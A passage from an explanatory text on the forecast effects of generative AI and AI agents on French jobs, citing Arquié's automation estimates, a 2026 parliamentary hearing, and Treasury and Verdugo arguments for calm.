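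Forecasts for such systems vary a lot. The economist Axelle Arquié and her co-authors, whom Chopard and colleagues cite, estimate that 3.8% of the content of French jobs is at risk from generative AI now and that 16.3% will be within two to five years. If companies adopt AI agents widely, over 30% of tasks could become automatable in more than 40% of occupations. In April 2026, a parliamentary committee heard Arquié and Bunel in a session whose title ended with the question "can one anticipate?" (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* (2026)).

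The Treasury economists think creative destruction is more likely than mass replacement, which is close to Bouzou's position. But they rely on much the same history as he does, so their agreement supports him less than an independent opinion would. Verdugo (2025), in *L'IA et l'emploi*, offers a reason for calm that does not depend on that history. Birth rates have fallen so far in industrial countries that employers may struggle to find workers in the coming decades. Unemployment could then stay low even if AI destroyed more jobs than it created.
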